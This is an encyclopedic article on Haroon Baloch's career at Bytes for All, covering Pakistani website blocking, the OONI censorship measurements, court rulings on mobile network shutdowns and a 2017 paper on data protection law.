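# Haroon Baloch: Career and Research at Bytes for All, Pakistan

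## From journalism to digital-rights research, up to 2016

Haroon Baloch is a journalist and digital-rights researcher in Islamabad. Since 2014 he has worked with Bytes for All, a Pakistani human rights organisation that specialises in information and communication technology, and by July 2022 he was its senior program manager. He has worked there on website blocking, network shutdowns (deliberate suspensions of mobile or internet service) and data protection. In October 2017 he co-wrote a study that measured which websites Pakistani networks blocked.

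*Expression Restricted*, a May 2015 report by Baig and Khan for Bytes for All, is Baloch's earliest known research credit. Baig and Khan found that the government published no list of blocked websites and usually gave no reason for a block. Digital-rights groups learned of new blocks mostly from news reports and word of mouth. Such research matters because the state discloses so little, and anyone who wants to contest a block in court or at the United Nations has to document it first.

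### Bytes for All, the regulator and the cybercrime law

Frederick Noronha and Partha Sarker founded Bytes for All as a loose network of volunteers across South Asia. It ran mailing lists and publications about access to technology. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of organisations working on internet rights, gave it an honorary one-year membership. APC quoted the coordinators, who were relieved that an international body had finally taken a volunteer mailing list seriously.

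By 2015 the Pakistani organisation Bytes for All called itself a human rights think tank. It trained activists in digital security, campaigned against censorship and surveillance, and ran Take Back The Tech!, a campaign on violence against women. It also did work close to journalism by operating PakVoices, which Free Press Unlimited's *NNIBN Pakistan, PakVoices* describes as a platform for citizen journalists in regions with almost no local press. After the government blocked YouTube in September 2012 over the film *Innocence of Muslims*, Bytes for All petitioned the Lahore High Court against the ban. In the petition, it also asked for a list of every blocked site, with the reason and legal basis for each. The ban was still in force in May 2015, after 27 hearings.

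Its second network is the Asian Forum for Human Rights and Development (FORUM-ASIA), which had 58 member organisations in 19 countries in 2017. Shahzad Ahmad, the country director of Bytes for All, sat on APC's executive board and represented Bytes for All at FORUM-ASIA, according to a biography published by Cyber Dialogue, a Canadian conference on internet governance. These ties gave the small organisation research partners abroad and co-signatories for its public statements.

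Bytes for All confronts the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), the state regulator of phone and internet companies, more often than any other institution. The PTA orders these companies to block websites, and their registration terms oblige them to follow its directions. A company that refuses can lose its licence. Until March 2015, a committee of ministries and intelligence services decided what to block. After Bolo Bhi, another digital-rights group, challenged the committee in court, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif disbanded it and gave its powers to the PTA. Baig and Khan thought this was a poor remedy. They argued that the PTA was a technical body with no expertise in judging speech, and that the 1996 telecommunications law gave it no right to control content. Baloch wrote in 2018 that the PTA also suspends mobile networks in major cities, often without notice.

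Pakistan had no cybercrime law in force at that point, as an earlier ordinance had lapsed in 2009. The government returned to cybercrime legislation after the Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar in December 2014, so the new bill took shape as a counter-terrorism measure. Bytes for All and Media Matters for Democracy, a Pakistani NGO, drew up a Charter of Demands against the bill, and APC's *Pakistan* lists APC among the charter's supporters. Parliament passed the bill anyway, as the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016 (PECA), and amended it in 2025.

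Section 20 of the Act, as Parliament passed it in 2016, sets a penalty of up to three years in prison, a fine of up to one million rupees, or both for knowingly publishing false information that harms a person's reputation or privacy. Section 37 gives the PTA legal authority it had lacked to remove or block online material without a court order when it considers this necessary for the glory of Islam, the security of Pakistan, public order, decency or morality, among other grounds. Those grounds closely follow the exceptions to free speech in Article 19 of the constitution. Baig and Khan had objected to these exceptions a year before the Act passed, because neither the constitution nor the penal code defines "decency" or "morality".

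The authorities' use of the law soon drew its own complaints. *Pakistan* (2017), a joint statement by FORUM-ASIA and Bytes for All, describes the case of Zafar Achakzai, a newspaper journalist in Quetta. Armed men took Achakzai from home on 25 June 2017 and four days later handed him to federal investigators, who brought a PECA charge over a Facebook post. Both groups are campaigning organisations, but their statement gives names and dates that a reader can check.

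### Reporting, 2011 to 2015

Baloch reposted much of his published work on a personal blog, which is the main record of his years as a reporter. The posts range from *Changing environment and Pakistan's crises* (2011), an essay on water and energy for the magazine Weekly Pulse, to *Pakistani working women on average earn Rs. 8,000 only* (2015), a story for Newsline. The 2011 essay mixes reporting and opinion. Baloch interviewed the head of the state agricultural research council, who said that Pakistan had enough water but managed it badly. He also treated "water theft by India" as settled fact and argued for a large dam at Kalabagh.

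*Disaster in slow motion* (Baloch, 2012), a June 2012 article on Himalayan glaciers, contains more reporting. Baloch spoke to a climatologist, the person who wrote Pakistan's climate policy, the director of a water council and a farmer in Dajal, a district town in Punjab. The authorities had cut off canal water there in 2008, and crop production fell by as much as 40 to 50 percent within three years. The Express Tribune, which published the article, described Baloch as an Islamabad journalist employed by an unnamed private television company.

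In early 2013 Baloch was also reporting for the Pakistan Broadcasting Corporation, the national radio broadcaster. The two stories that survive on the blog are straightforward reports on the opening of a spring festival in Islamabad in February and a rally in Lahore in March where the politician Imran Khan made six promises to voters.

His article on the Islamabad gunman, dated 17 August 2013, is much more personal. Two days earlier the gunman, Sikandar, accompanied by his wife, had held off police in the capital for more than five hours while news channels broadcast the standoff live and interviewed him by telephone. Baloch wrote that as a television reporter he had routinely seen the race to break news push journalism aside. He compared the coverage with the Gladbeck hostage crisis of August 1988, when German reporters interviewed two bank robbers and their hostages live and one journalist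 got into the getaway car. In his view the Pakistani channels had given the gunman the attention he wanted, set themselves up as mediators and stood so close that police could not risk opening fire.

Germany's press council afterwards barred interviews with hostage-takers during a hostage situation, and in 2013 Baloch asked whether Pakistan could do the same. He faulted the broadcasting regulator for lacking the foresight to prevent the on-air interviews. Baloch, who later spent years documenting state control of speech, was then prepared to see a regulator restrain live television in an emergency, but he also welcomed the media's earlier victory over "draconian press laws" and called for broadcasters to take responsibility for themselves.

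Two weeks later he addressed the treatment of religious minorities. Drawing on a speech by Pakistan's founder, Muhammad Ali Jinnah, he argued that the country had abandoned Jinnah's promise of tolerance. He cited attacks on Christians and the abduction and forced conversion of Hindu girls.

Baloch was still working as a journalist in mid-2014. His post *Terror challenges in Pakistan* (Baloch, 2014) links to an interview with the radio station WDEL in Wilmington, Delaware, about the 8 June attack on Karachi's airport. The post calls him a "visiting journalist" but doesn't name an exchange programme or host.

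The Newsline story, which he reposted in August 2015, dates from after his move to Bytes for All. Using official statistics, Baloch reported that 15.76 percent of Pakistani women were employed and that they earned just over 8,000 rupees a month on average, against a minimum wage of 13,000. He mistakenly gave Punjab's share of the female workforce as 12.92 percent. The four provincial figures add up to exactly 15.76, so they are portions of the national employment rate, and Punjab's share of working women is about 82 percent. The only person he quoted, the gender activist Zoya Rehman, worked for Bytes for All. The blog copy names her employer but does not mention that Baloch had a role there too.

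### Degree, teaching and the move to Bytes for All

Baloch holds an M.Phil in Media Studies from the Islamia University of Bahawalpur, according to *Haroon Baloch*, his self-written profile on Paydesk, a website where journalists offer freelance services. His thesis was on the role of Facebook in interfaith harmony in Pakistan. The profile gives no year for the degree, and no independent confirmation has been found. The thesis subject fits his reporting on the treatment of minorities before he took up internet policy.

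The same profile dates his start at Bytes for All, as "researcher and advocacy officer", to 2014. The organisation's own report credits him in May 2015, which supports this at least indirectly. On Paydesk he mentions contract work teaching media students at a university, and an undated profile from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) lists him as visiting faculty at a public university in Islamabad. Neither source names the university.

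### *Expression Restricted*

Asad Baig and Sadaf Khan wrote the 2015 report. Baloch and Mohammad Arsalan Saeed were its research assistants, and the lawyer Kamran Arif advised on legal questions. The credits do not show which interviews or cases Baloch handled. The judgements in the report are Baig and Khan's.

The report was part of APC-IMPACT (India, Malaysia, Pakistan Advocacy for Change through Technology), a project in which APC worked with the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India, EMPOWER in Malaysia and Bytes for All to promote rights on the internet. The project started with baseline research on conditions in each country. Bytes for All also produced a companion report on freedom of assembly and association online, but APC did not name the researchers when it announced that report.

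The paper used the APC-La Rue framework as its yardstick. In a 2011 report, Frank La Rue, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, set out how states should treat speech on the internet. APC turned that report and a UN committee's guidance on the right to free expression into a checklist. Bytes for All adapted the checklist to Pakistan, adding items on religious expression, the safety of journalists and disconnections that the state justifies by security threats. It dropped an item on child pornography because Pakistan bans all pornography.

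The result was 23 statements of good practice, such as "State provides lists of blocked and filtered websites", grouped under seven headings. "Yes" meant that laws and practices protected the right in question, "No" that no effective protection existed, and "Uncertain" that the evidence was inconclusive. Pakistan did not receive a "Yes" for any statement.

| Heading | No | Uncertain | Evidence behind the grades |
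|---|---|---|---|
| General protection of expression | 3 | 1 | Undefined exceptions in the constitution |
| Blocking and filtering | 4 | 0 | The YouTube ban; no public list of blocked sites |
| Criminal penalties for legitimate expression | 3 | 1 | Criminal defamation; journalists' accounts of self-censorship |
| Liability of internet companies | 0 | 4 | No governing law; secrecy about state requests |
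| Disconnection | 2 | 0 | An outage of about 12 hours in Islamabad and Quetta on 23 March 2015 |
| Religious expression | 3 | 0 | Blasphemy laws; penal provisions against the Ahmadi minority |
| Safety of journalists and bloggers | 1 | 1 | About 105 deaths of media workers since 2000 |

One of the sixteen "No" grades is doubtful. Baig and Khan gave it to the statement that the state does not regularly prosecute, jail or fine journalists and bloggers for libel, but they call the same grade "uncertain" in their concluding analysis. Their evidence fits "uncertain" better, because they found few legal cases against bloggers and a great deal of harassment by private groups, which the state failed to stop.

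According to the analysis, political argument on Pakistani social media was loud and often abusive in 2014 and 2015, and the government tolerated most of it, including sustained attacks on the ruling party. It blocked material on subjects involving the security forces, including websites about Balochistan, the province with a separatist insurgency, and a Facebook page that had hosted discussion of the colonial-era law governing the tribal areas. It also briefly blocked the online film database IMDb in November 2013, and critics suspected the reason was its page for a short film about abductions by security agencies. Because the authorities rarely explained a block, Baig and Khan had to infer the motive from the pattern of cases.

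Ahmadis, whom Pakistan's penal code forbids from calling themselves Muslims, had almost stopped speaking for themselves online. An Ahmadi journalist told the researchers that bloggers from the community hid their faith for fear of attack.

Baig and Khan conceded part of the government's case. Militants had used mobile phones to set off bombs, and online incitement had led to violence against bloggers, so restrictions and disconnections rested on "some evidence". They objected to the breadth of the measures and the lack of any explanation. They also acknowledged that a significant part of their own material was anecdotal, drawn from press reports, officials' remarks, company transparency reports and interviews. Such sources can establish that a particular site went down on a particular day, but not how many sites were blocked overall or whether every provider blocked the same ones.

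The report closed with 17 recommendations, 13 of them for the government. It recommended that the government lift the YouTube ban and publish the complete list of blocked sites with reasons. It also recommended that the PTA explain how it decides what to block, let people apply to have a block lifted, and use the mildest measure that works. In YouTube's case, that could have meant a warning before the offending film.

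## Censorship, shutdowns and United Nations advocacy, 2017 to 2018

For his next major study, Baloch and two colleagues used software to measure blocking directly, whereas Baig and Khan had relied on reports and interviews. *Internet Censorship in Pakistan*, by Bytes for All and the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), appeared on 18 October 2017. OONI makes free software that tests whether a network blocks websites and apps. The byline on Baloch's blog lists him first, followed by Maria Xynou and Arturo Filastò of OONI. Baloch also took the study's opening photograph, but there is no record of how the three divided the research and writing.

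### How the web test worked

Anonymous volunteers in Pakistan ran the software, which tried to load each web page over the volunteer's own connection and from a control server, then compared the results. Loading a page takes three steps, and an internet provider can interfere with any of them.

| Step | What normally happens | Possible sign of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| DNS lookup | A directory server turns the site's name into a numerical address | The volunteer and the control server receive different addresses |
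| TCP connection | The computer connects to that address | The volunteer's connection fails |
| HTTP request | The computer asks for the page and receives it | The request fails, the status code differs, or the page's length, headers and title all differ |

In DNS tampering, the provider's directory server returns a wrong numerical address, so the browser reaches the wrong site or none. A blockpage is a notice that the provider sends instead of the requested page. Pakistani providers sent theirs through transparent proxies, which intercept web traffic without any action by the user.

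A mismatch can occur without censorship, because large sites often direct people to the nearest server or show different content in different countries, and servers sometimes fail. OONI therefore calls a block confirmed only when it detects a blockpage. The headline result seems inconsistent with that rule, because the researchers reported blockpages for "many" of the confirmed addresses and DNS tampering for the others. They were stricter about Khabaristan Times, a satirical news site. Sources close to the PTA had told Bytes for All that the regulator had blocked it, and one measurement pointed to DNS tampering, but Baloch, Xynou and Filastò did not count the block as confirmed because they had only that measurement.

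The tests ran from 5 October 2014 to 22 September 2017 on the networks of 22 internet providers. They covered 950 addresses particularly relevant to Pakistan and 1,107 international ones, from lists maintained by the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group. The researchers confirmed blocks on 210 addresses.

### What the providers blocked

Most of the blocked material was pornography, religious content that the authorities consider blasphemous, or political dissent. Providers also blocked many web proxies, which people use to get around blocks.

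Much of the religious material concerned "Everybody Draw Mohammed Day", a 2010 campaign that the American cartoonist Molly Norris started after death threats against the makers of the television show *South Park*. Providers blocked YouTube clips, Twitter accounts and blog posts, as well as Wikipedia's general articles on Muhammad and Gabriel, but left the rest of these services accessible. The researchers called this "smart" filtering and suggested that blocking an entire popular service had political or social drawbacks.

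Such filtering depends on HTTP, the unencrypted web protocol, which lets a provider see exactly which page a user wants. With HTTPS, the encrypted version, the provider can see the site but not the page, so it has to block the whole site or none of it. The researchers reported that only unencrypted pages were affected, but one blog post in their table has an HTTPS address, which they do not explain. By 2017 YouTube, Twitter and other large sites were sending visitors to HTTPS automatically, so many of the old blocks no longer worked. By then, however, officials could ask Google to remove material from the Pakistani version of YouTube, which had been running since January 2016.

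Providers also blocked smaller sites that lacked the protection of HTTPS. These were news and independence websites of the Baluch, an ethnic minority whose name is also spelled Baloch, and the website of a non-profit organisation that reports on abuses against the Hazara minority. One blocked address, Baloch Voice, had since become a site about online marketing. The researchers took this as a hint that providers blocked Baluch sites "almost indiscriminately", but an old, unchecked blocklist could equally explain it.

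WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger stayed reachable during the tests. Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, was mostly reachable too.

The 210 blocked addresses are a minimum, and probably a tiny part of the total. The PTA had told the Supreme Court in March 2016 that it had restricted at least 84,000 websites and pages for obscene content. The study is also weak evidence of differences between providers, because the vast majority of measurements came from a single network, including all but one of the entries in the tables of Baluch and religious sites. Masood (2017) therefore overstated the result in the Dawn newspaper article *More than 200 URLs blocked in Pakistan in three years*, which said that 22 providers had blocked the 210 addresses. A network test also cannot show who ordered a block or why, so the researchers inferred the political motive for blocking minority sites from the content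 of those sites.

Baloch told Masood that the findings generally highlighted political dissent since 2014 and that the situation had "worsened since January 2017", after several bloggers disappeared. The study has no figures showing that blocking rose after that date, and its uneven testing would make such a comparison unreliable, so his remark makes more sense as a judgement about the wider crackdown. Nighat Dad of the Digital Rights Foundation, another Pakistani group, was not surprised by the results. She guessed that a full test would find several hundred blocked addresses, far fewer than the PTA's own count.

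### The opinion pieces of May 2017

Baloch had already written about the bloggers in two articles for the Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper. In the first, *Silencing dissent* (9 May 2017), he admitted that he had begun to hold back lawful speech for fear that people would label him a blasphemer or a traitor.

Baloch accepted that states should act against hate speech and incitement to violence, but he objected to Pakistan's blasphemy laws, which he considered so vague that people could use them to settle petty disputes. Mobs attacked the accused before any trial, and the courts were slow. Junaid Hafeez, a university lecturer, for example, had been in prison since 2013. Baloch preferred the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN text on the boundary between hate speech and legitimate expression, and pointed out that it built on a UN resolution that Pakistan had co-sponsored.

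He also described a newer trend of using blasphemy accusations to silence progressive voices on social media. His first example was Saqlain Haider, whom an anti-terrorism court sentenced to 13 years in prison in 2015. The example is imperfect because, according to OONI and Bytes for All, the state tried Haider, a Shia, under the Anti-Terrorism Act over "objectionable" Facebook posts.

The day after the article appeared, the PTA texted millions of people, warning them not to share blasphemous content and asking them to report it. On 14 May the interior minister ordered federal investigators to act against people who "dishonoured" the army online. Human Rights Watch's *Pakistan Escalating Crackdown Internet Dissent* (2017) presents both steps as part of a growing clampdown.

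Baloch (2017) returned to the subject on 25 May in *Speechless Republic*. He wrote that five bloggers and a minority-rights activist had been abducted, and that at least three of the bloggers had criticised military policy. Online accusers then presented the abductions as punishment for blasphemy, and the families had to hold a press conference to declare that the men were Muslims. Baloch thought some penalties in PECA, the 2016 cybercrime law, were disproportionate, especially prison for defamation, but he did not reject the whole law. He noted that right-wing parties had supported such laws but were alarmed when investigators began summoning political workers for criticising the military. With an election approaching, he worried about the future of social media as a campaign tool.

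Baloch claimed that blasphemy accusations over online expression had become more frequent. Bytes for All had found at least eight in its monitoring between May 2016 and May 2017, but without a figure for the previous year, that count does not show an increase.

### The United Nations review

In *Speechless Republic*, Baloch also discussed Pakistan's upcoming Universal Periodic Review (UPR) in November, a UN process in which other states examine a member state's human rights record and civil society groups can submit evidence. Bytes for All, APC and FORUM-ASIA made a joint submission, *Human Rights Review*, with a coalition of thirteen Pakistani organisations. It covered "shrinking spaces" for rights, online and offline. The groups consulted about 30 people from civil society, the media and universities, and compared Pakistan's earlier commitments with what had happened.

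At the previous review, in 2012, the Netherlands had recommended that Pakistan remove restrictions on internet access. In response, the groups cited the PTA's own blocking figures. Pakistan had also promised to end impunity for attacks on journalists, but the groups cited a count of 30 journalists and media workers killed from 2012 to 2017, some for unconfirmed motives. They also cited 1,479 blasphemy cases reported between 1987 and 2016, of which 506 involved Ahmadi defendants, 208 Christians and 26 Hindus. These minorities make up about 4 percent of the population but accounted for half the cases.

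The submission lists organisations as its authors, and no known source credits Baloch with a part in it. Whole paragraphs on blocking and PECA reappear in the OONI study, including an error that puts the maximum fine for defamation at 10 million rupees. The Act set it at one million, the figure Baloch used in May. The overlap suggests that Bytes for All reused its own text, but does not show who wrote it.

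The hearing took place in Geneva on 13 November 2017. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2017), Foreign Minister Khawaja Muhammad Asif asked other states to judge Pakistan in light of terrorism, which had killed around 50,000 civilians and nearly 10,000 soldiers and police. The delegation said that Article 19 of the constitution preserved free expression and that journalists' safety was of paramount importance. It called the blasphemy laws non-discriminatory because they applied to Muslims and non-Muslims alike, with safeguards against abuse. In this defence, it did not explain why minorities made up half the defendants or address the penal provisions aimed specifically at Ahmadis.

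Baloch wrote his response, *UPR review* (2017), on the day of the hearing. The government had cited more than 100 media channels and hundreds of newspapers in its written report as proof of freedom. Baloch called this a lie. In his view, the number of outlets did not show whether journalists could work without threats, kidnapping or torture. He accepted restrictions on speech if the law provided for them and a democratic society needed them, but argued that Pakistan's went much further.

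Baloch supported this with "a recent report by a digital rights group" based on three years of network data. The description matches the OONI study, published less than a month earlier. He did not disclose that he had co-written the study, and his author note omitted Bytes for All, which the notes on his May articles had named.

At the review, 111 delegations spoke. The International Commission of Jurists, a legal rights organisation, counted 289 recommendations to Pakistan, up from 167 in 2012. In March 2018, FIDH and the Human Rights Commission of Pakistan called the government's response a missed opportunity.

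### The ruling against network shutdowns

Meanwhile, a challenge to network shutdowns was before the Islamabad High Court. In one of the disputed orders, sent at 12.27 a.m. on 28 March 2016, the PTA told mobile companies to cut all voice and data services within 10 kilometres of D-Chowk, a square in central Islamabad, by 12.30. Almost six hours later, it told them to restore service by 7 a.m. The Supreme Court of Pakistan's *Civil Appeals No. 977 & 978 of 2018* (2020) reproduces both messages.

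Four people petitioned the court in April 2016 through the lawyer Umer Gilani. Technology Times reported that one was a working mother who depended on her phone to reach her seven-year-old daughter. CM Pak, the mobile company that trades as Zong, brought its own appeal, arguing that the PTA was forcing it to break its obligation to give customers uninterrupted service.

Gilani relied on a 2015 report about the effects of shutdowns in Pakistan. Baloch did not co-write the report, which IHRB's *Mobile Network Shutdowns Declared Illegal in Pakistan* (2018) attributes to Lucy Purdon of IHRB, Arsalan Ashraf of Bytes for All and Ben Wagner of the Centre for Internet and Human Rights.

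The PTA's lawyer said the regulator only passed on the federal government's orders. The government relied on section 54(2) of the 1996 telecommunications law, which gives it "preference and priority" in telecommunication systems for the defence and security of Pakistan (The Express Tribune, *IHC declares suspension of mobile phone service for security against law*, 2018). Gilani replied that section 54(3) governed the suspension of services and required the president to proclaim an emergency first.

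On 26 February 2018, Justice Athar Minallah of the Islamabad High Court ruled for the petitioners in *FAO No. 42 of 2016*. He rejected the government's argument because fears about public safety or an "untoward incident" did not meet the conditions of section 54(2), and because priority in using a network was different from switching it off. A government policy directive of December 2009 provided for shutdowns on security grounds, but Minallah held that it could not override the statute and was void where it conflicted with section 54(3).

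The government appealed the ruling, arguing that national security mattered more than phone service and that the Pakistan Day parade on 23 March was approaching. On 20 March, 22 days after the ruling, two judges of the same court suspended it until early May, according to *IHC allows cellular service suspension for time being* (Shehzad, 2018). Digital Rights Monitor, a Pakistani news site, soon received reports of suspended service in parts of Islamabad and neighbouring Rawalpindi.

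### Baloch on the duties of telecom companies

Baloch's commentary for IHRB, *Reflections on the Pakistan Ruling Banning Network Shutdowns* (2018), is dated 23 March, three days after the suspension, but does not mention it. He welcomed the judgment as a precedent for the region and regretted that Minallah had not recognised access to telecommunications as part of the constitutional right to life. Pakistan's Supreme Court had already extended that right to cover a healthy environment and natural gas.

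The more original part of Baloch's commentary is about the companies' duties to their customers, which the judgment did not address. Baloch wrote that a telecommunications rule required the companies to tell customers in advance about a suspension and the reason for it. They were also responsible for keeping emergency numbers available, and most did not. He cited the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should identify and address the harm that their operations cause. In his view, the companies had become part of the government's encroachment on rights by silently obeying the PTA. They had never consulted their customers about shutdowns, and CM Pak went to court only after the judges asked the companies to respond to the citizens' petition. He credited Telenor Pakistan, however, with helping the 2015 researchers.

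The order of 28 March 2016 complicates part of this criticism, because a company with three minutes to cut its network cannot give meaningful advance notice, and the PTA could revoke its licence if it refused to comply. Baloch's case is stronger on what companies could have done between shutdowns, such as challenging the orders earlier.

He also accepted that a short, lawful shutdown could be justified against a specific and imminent threat. He repeated the 2015 report's recommendations that shutdowns be limited in area and duration, that the authorities inform the public where possible, and that emergency services keep working. These conditions are looser than Minallah's because they do not require a presidential emergency.

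### The Supreme Court reversal

On 22 April 2020 the Supreme Court set aside the High Court judgment. Justice Umar Ata Bandial, writing for a two-judge bench, held that Minallah had misread the law. Section 54(3) was for national emergencies, when the government might cut services over a wide area for a long time. Section 8(2)(c), which allows policy directives on national security, covered brief, local shutdowns before a threat materialised. The 2009 directive was therefore valid, and the remaining question was whether the PTA had used it reasonably and fairly.

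Bandial thought it had. The shutdown of 28 March 2016 came during a protest that badly damaged public property, and he saw similar security reasons for suspensions around religious processions and the Pakistan Day parade. He also faulted CM Pak for going to court before complaining to the government.

Malik (2020) reports in *SC upholds govt's policy to suspend mobile services* that Gilani objected that the order never mentioned "fundamental rights". The phrase appears once, in a passage about emergencies, but Bandial did not weigh phone users' rights to communicate against security. Tahir (2020) made a more precise legal objection in *Supreme Court of Pakistan grants federal government the power to arbitrarily restrict*. Section 8(1) permits only directives consistent with the rest of the Act, so the limits in section 54 should still apply. Bandial saw no inconsistency because he thought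 the two sections dealt with different situations. But section 8(2)(c) does not mention suspending services, while section 54(3) does and sets a strict condition for it. Tahir's reading therefore fits the text better. Bandial's reading is the law, but opponents can still argue that a particular shutdown order was unreasonable.

### Blocking and shutdowns in 2025 and 2026

Shutdowns have continued, especially in politically tense regions. Balochistan had a mobile internet blackout in August 2025. Dissident Voice's *Digital Siege of Balochistan* (2025), a strongly partisan opinion article, quotes a climate activist in the port of Gwadar who missed grant deadlines and lost international partners. In a more recent joint appeal, The Future of Free Speech's *International and Local Civil Society Appeal to End Restrictions*, rights groups call for the government to fully restore broadband and mobile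 internet in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and publish every shutdown order.

Interference has also become harder to identify. Aziz and Krishnamurthy write in *TLPC and Bolo Bhi Explore Global Perspectives on Content Regulation* that disruptions and slow connections have been normal since the start of 2024. Explanations have included a national firewall, damaged undersea cables and upgrades to a web-management system, and officials have contradicted one another about them.

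OONI's tests can miss this kind of interference. Anam Baloch, a digital-rights researcher (not Haroon Baloch), told Index on Censorship, a free-expression magazine, that users had reported trouble with WhatsApp and Instagram while OONI's tests showed both working. She said this was because the authorities were not blocking the entire platforms. The WhatsApp test in the 2017 study checked whether the app's servers could be reached, so it could miss a slow connection or a block on a single feature.

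## Data protection and program management, 2017 to 2026

A month after the OONI study, Baloch and three colleagues published *Electronic Data Protection in Pakistan* (Gilani, Baloch and colleagues, 2017), a paper on the personal data that the state and private companies hold. They argued that the country urgently needed a data protection law to govern how organisations collect, store, use and share information about people, and an independent authority to enforce it.

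The lead author, Umer Gilani, was the lawyer then challenging network shutdowns in the Islamabad High Court. The other authors were Shaheera Jalil Albasit and Furhan Hussain. Bytes for All produced the paper with APC and Privacy International, a British charity that campaigns against surveillance. The credits do not show who wrote which part, so no particular finding can be attributed to Baloch.

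### Gaps in the law

Pakistan had no general data protection law in 2017, but it protected some kinds of data. Article 14 of the constitution covers the "privacy of home", and judges had extended it beyond the home. A 1996 case about the tapping of a Supreme Court judge's telephone established that it covered phone calls. In 2004 the Lahore High Court struck down a State Bank circular that required banks to give the tax authorities their customers' income data. Banks had also had a statutory duty of secrecy since 1997.

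Several other laws gave the state wide access to private data, and Gilani and colleagues examined them one by one.

| Law | Power | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications law, 1996 | The government may authorise interception for national security or where it fears any offence | No standards and no need for a court warrant |
| Investigation for Fair Trial Act, 2013 | Judges may issue surveillance warrants in private, including to military intelligence agencies | The target has no way to challenge the warrant |
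| PECA, 2016 | Investigators may take data and hold it for 24 hours without a court order | An officer could alter the data before it becomes evidence |
| PECA, 2016 | Internet providers must keep records of customers' traffic for a year | No rules protect the stored records |
| PECA, 2016 | The government may share data with foreign governments and agencies | No oversight |
| Punjab Safe Cities Authority Act, 2016 | The province may run camera networks for public safety and "other purposes" | No data protection rules |

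They cited two European rulings on the storage of traffic records. The EU's highest court had struck down a similar directive as disproportionate, and a Dutch court had overturned a 12-month storage rule in March 2015.

Gilani and colleagues also objected to Pakistan's restrictions on encryption. In July 2011 the authorities had ordered internet providers to stop customers from using virtual private networks, which hide a user's traffic from the provider. PECA later let the authorities demand access to a suspect's encrypted data and made it an offence to supply technology for use in a crime. They feared that this offence would discourage programmers from writing encryption software, which journalists and human rights defenders needed to protect their sources and themselves.

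They treated laws against unauthorised access as a protection for personal data, but warned that the same laws could criminalise journalists who publish leaked documents in the public interest. Their recommendations include no exception for journalism that would resolve this conflict.

### The identity database and city cameras

The National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA), which issues Pakistan's identity cards, holds the largest store of personal data. Its register contains each citizen's address, date of birth and fingerprints, and the names of their parents, siblings, spouse and children.

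Gilani and colleagues accepted that the Election Commission could use this register to prepare voter rolls and that federal investigators could check it on a court's orders in a criminal case. But they said an unauthorised transfer for economic or political reasons would violate citizens' rights.

The NADRA Ordinance of 2000 requires the authority to make regulations for the security and secrecy of its data. Gilani and colleagues wrote that by 2017 NADRA had not made any, and that none of its employees had been prosecuted for violating the ordinance's privacy rules. They cited only their own research for both claims. Bytes for All had sent NADRA several right-to-information requests about its security and data sharing, but the paper includes no answers to them.

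The missing regulations also undermined the ordinance's harshest penalty. Section 29 carries up to 14 years in prison for using the data in breach of those regulations, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove an offence without them. Section 28 is more usable because it simply forbids employees to disclose information outside their normal duties, with a penalty of up to five years. Another provision protects officials who act "in good faith", which, according to the paper, would encourage misuse.

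Punjab's Safe City project added camera footage to the state's records. The authority that runs it had not published its regulations, and Bytes for All obtained them through a right-to-information request. The regulations allowed the authority to keep electronic data for up to seven years and set no rules for protecting it.

The paper is weakest on foreign access to Pakistani data. It describes SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that searched millions of people's data for habits associated with terrorists. Gilani and colleagues wrote that SKYNET had led to hundreds of automated drone strikes on civilians in Pakistan and Afghanistan, and that the United States must have got the data because the Pakistani government and phone companies protected it so badly. They cited no evidence for either claim. An intelligence agency can also intercept communications even if the organisation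 that holds the records protects them properly.

### Proposals for a new law

An Electronic Data Protection Bill had existed since 2005, but Parliament never passed it. Gilani and colleagues welcomed the idea of the bill but rejected its text. They objected mainly to section 4, which exempted federal, provincial and local government and would therefore probably have left out NADRA. Under the bill, victims were also expected to investigate a breach themselves before complaining to a sessions judge, who might lack the time or technical knowledge to deal with it.

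They proposed an independent commission, with security of tenure, to investigate complaints and prosecute offenders. A separate tribunal of senior legal and information technology professionals would decide the cases. In their closing recommendations, they compared the new authority to Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and called for a system to hold operators of large databases accountable for breaches.

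Gilani and colleagues recommended two possible models for the new law: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to take effect in May 2018, and a 2013 privacy bill drafted by the Centre for Internet and Society in India. The law would require organisations to get people's clear consent before collecting their data, allow people to withdraw that consent, and encourage organisations to remove or disguise identifying details. Gilani and colleagues also called for public education about personal data and for amendments to the 1996 telecommunications law. They considered its interception powers incompatible with the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds Pakistan.

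Two of their more detailed suggestions are hard to defend. The 2005 bill distinguished between a data controller, who decides why and how to process data, and a data processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. Gilani and colleagues found the distinction confusing and wanted to drop it, but the GDPR, one of their models, relies on it to allocate responsibility. For example, if a phone company hires a contractor to store customer records, the law has to specify what each must do when the records leak.

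They also suggested exempting anyone who handles a small volume of data, "say" 100 or 1,000 gigabytes. This would spare small businesses some paperwork, but volume is a poor measure of risk. A text record with a person's name, address and identity number takes up about one kilobyte, so a company could have held 100 million of them, most of the country's identity records, in 100 gigabytes and still been exempt.

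### A leaked identity record

In late 2017, no general law required NADRA to tell people when their records were leaked. If a NADRA clerk had copied a woman's record and sold it to a man who used it to harass her, she would probably have discovered the leak only when the harassment began.

She could have complained to the Federal Investigation Agency under section 16 of PECA. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Data Protection in Pakistan*, this section covers anyone who obtains, sells, possesses or uses another person's identity information without authorisation. The penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of up to five million rupees, or both. A victim can also ask the PTA to block or destroy the data. Gilani and colleagues listed the misuse of identity information among PECA's offences but did not discuss this second remedy, so they slightly understated what a victim could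 do.

Prosecutors could also have charged the clerk under section 28 of the NADRA Ordinance, although according to the paper they had never used it. As a last resort, the woman could have petitioned a High Court under Article 14. The 2004 bank ruling would have helped her, but she would have needed a lawyer and some evidence of where the data came from. The criminal complaints targeted the clerk and the harasser, and neither complaint would have required NADRA to fix the weakness that let the clerk copy the record.

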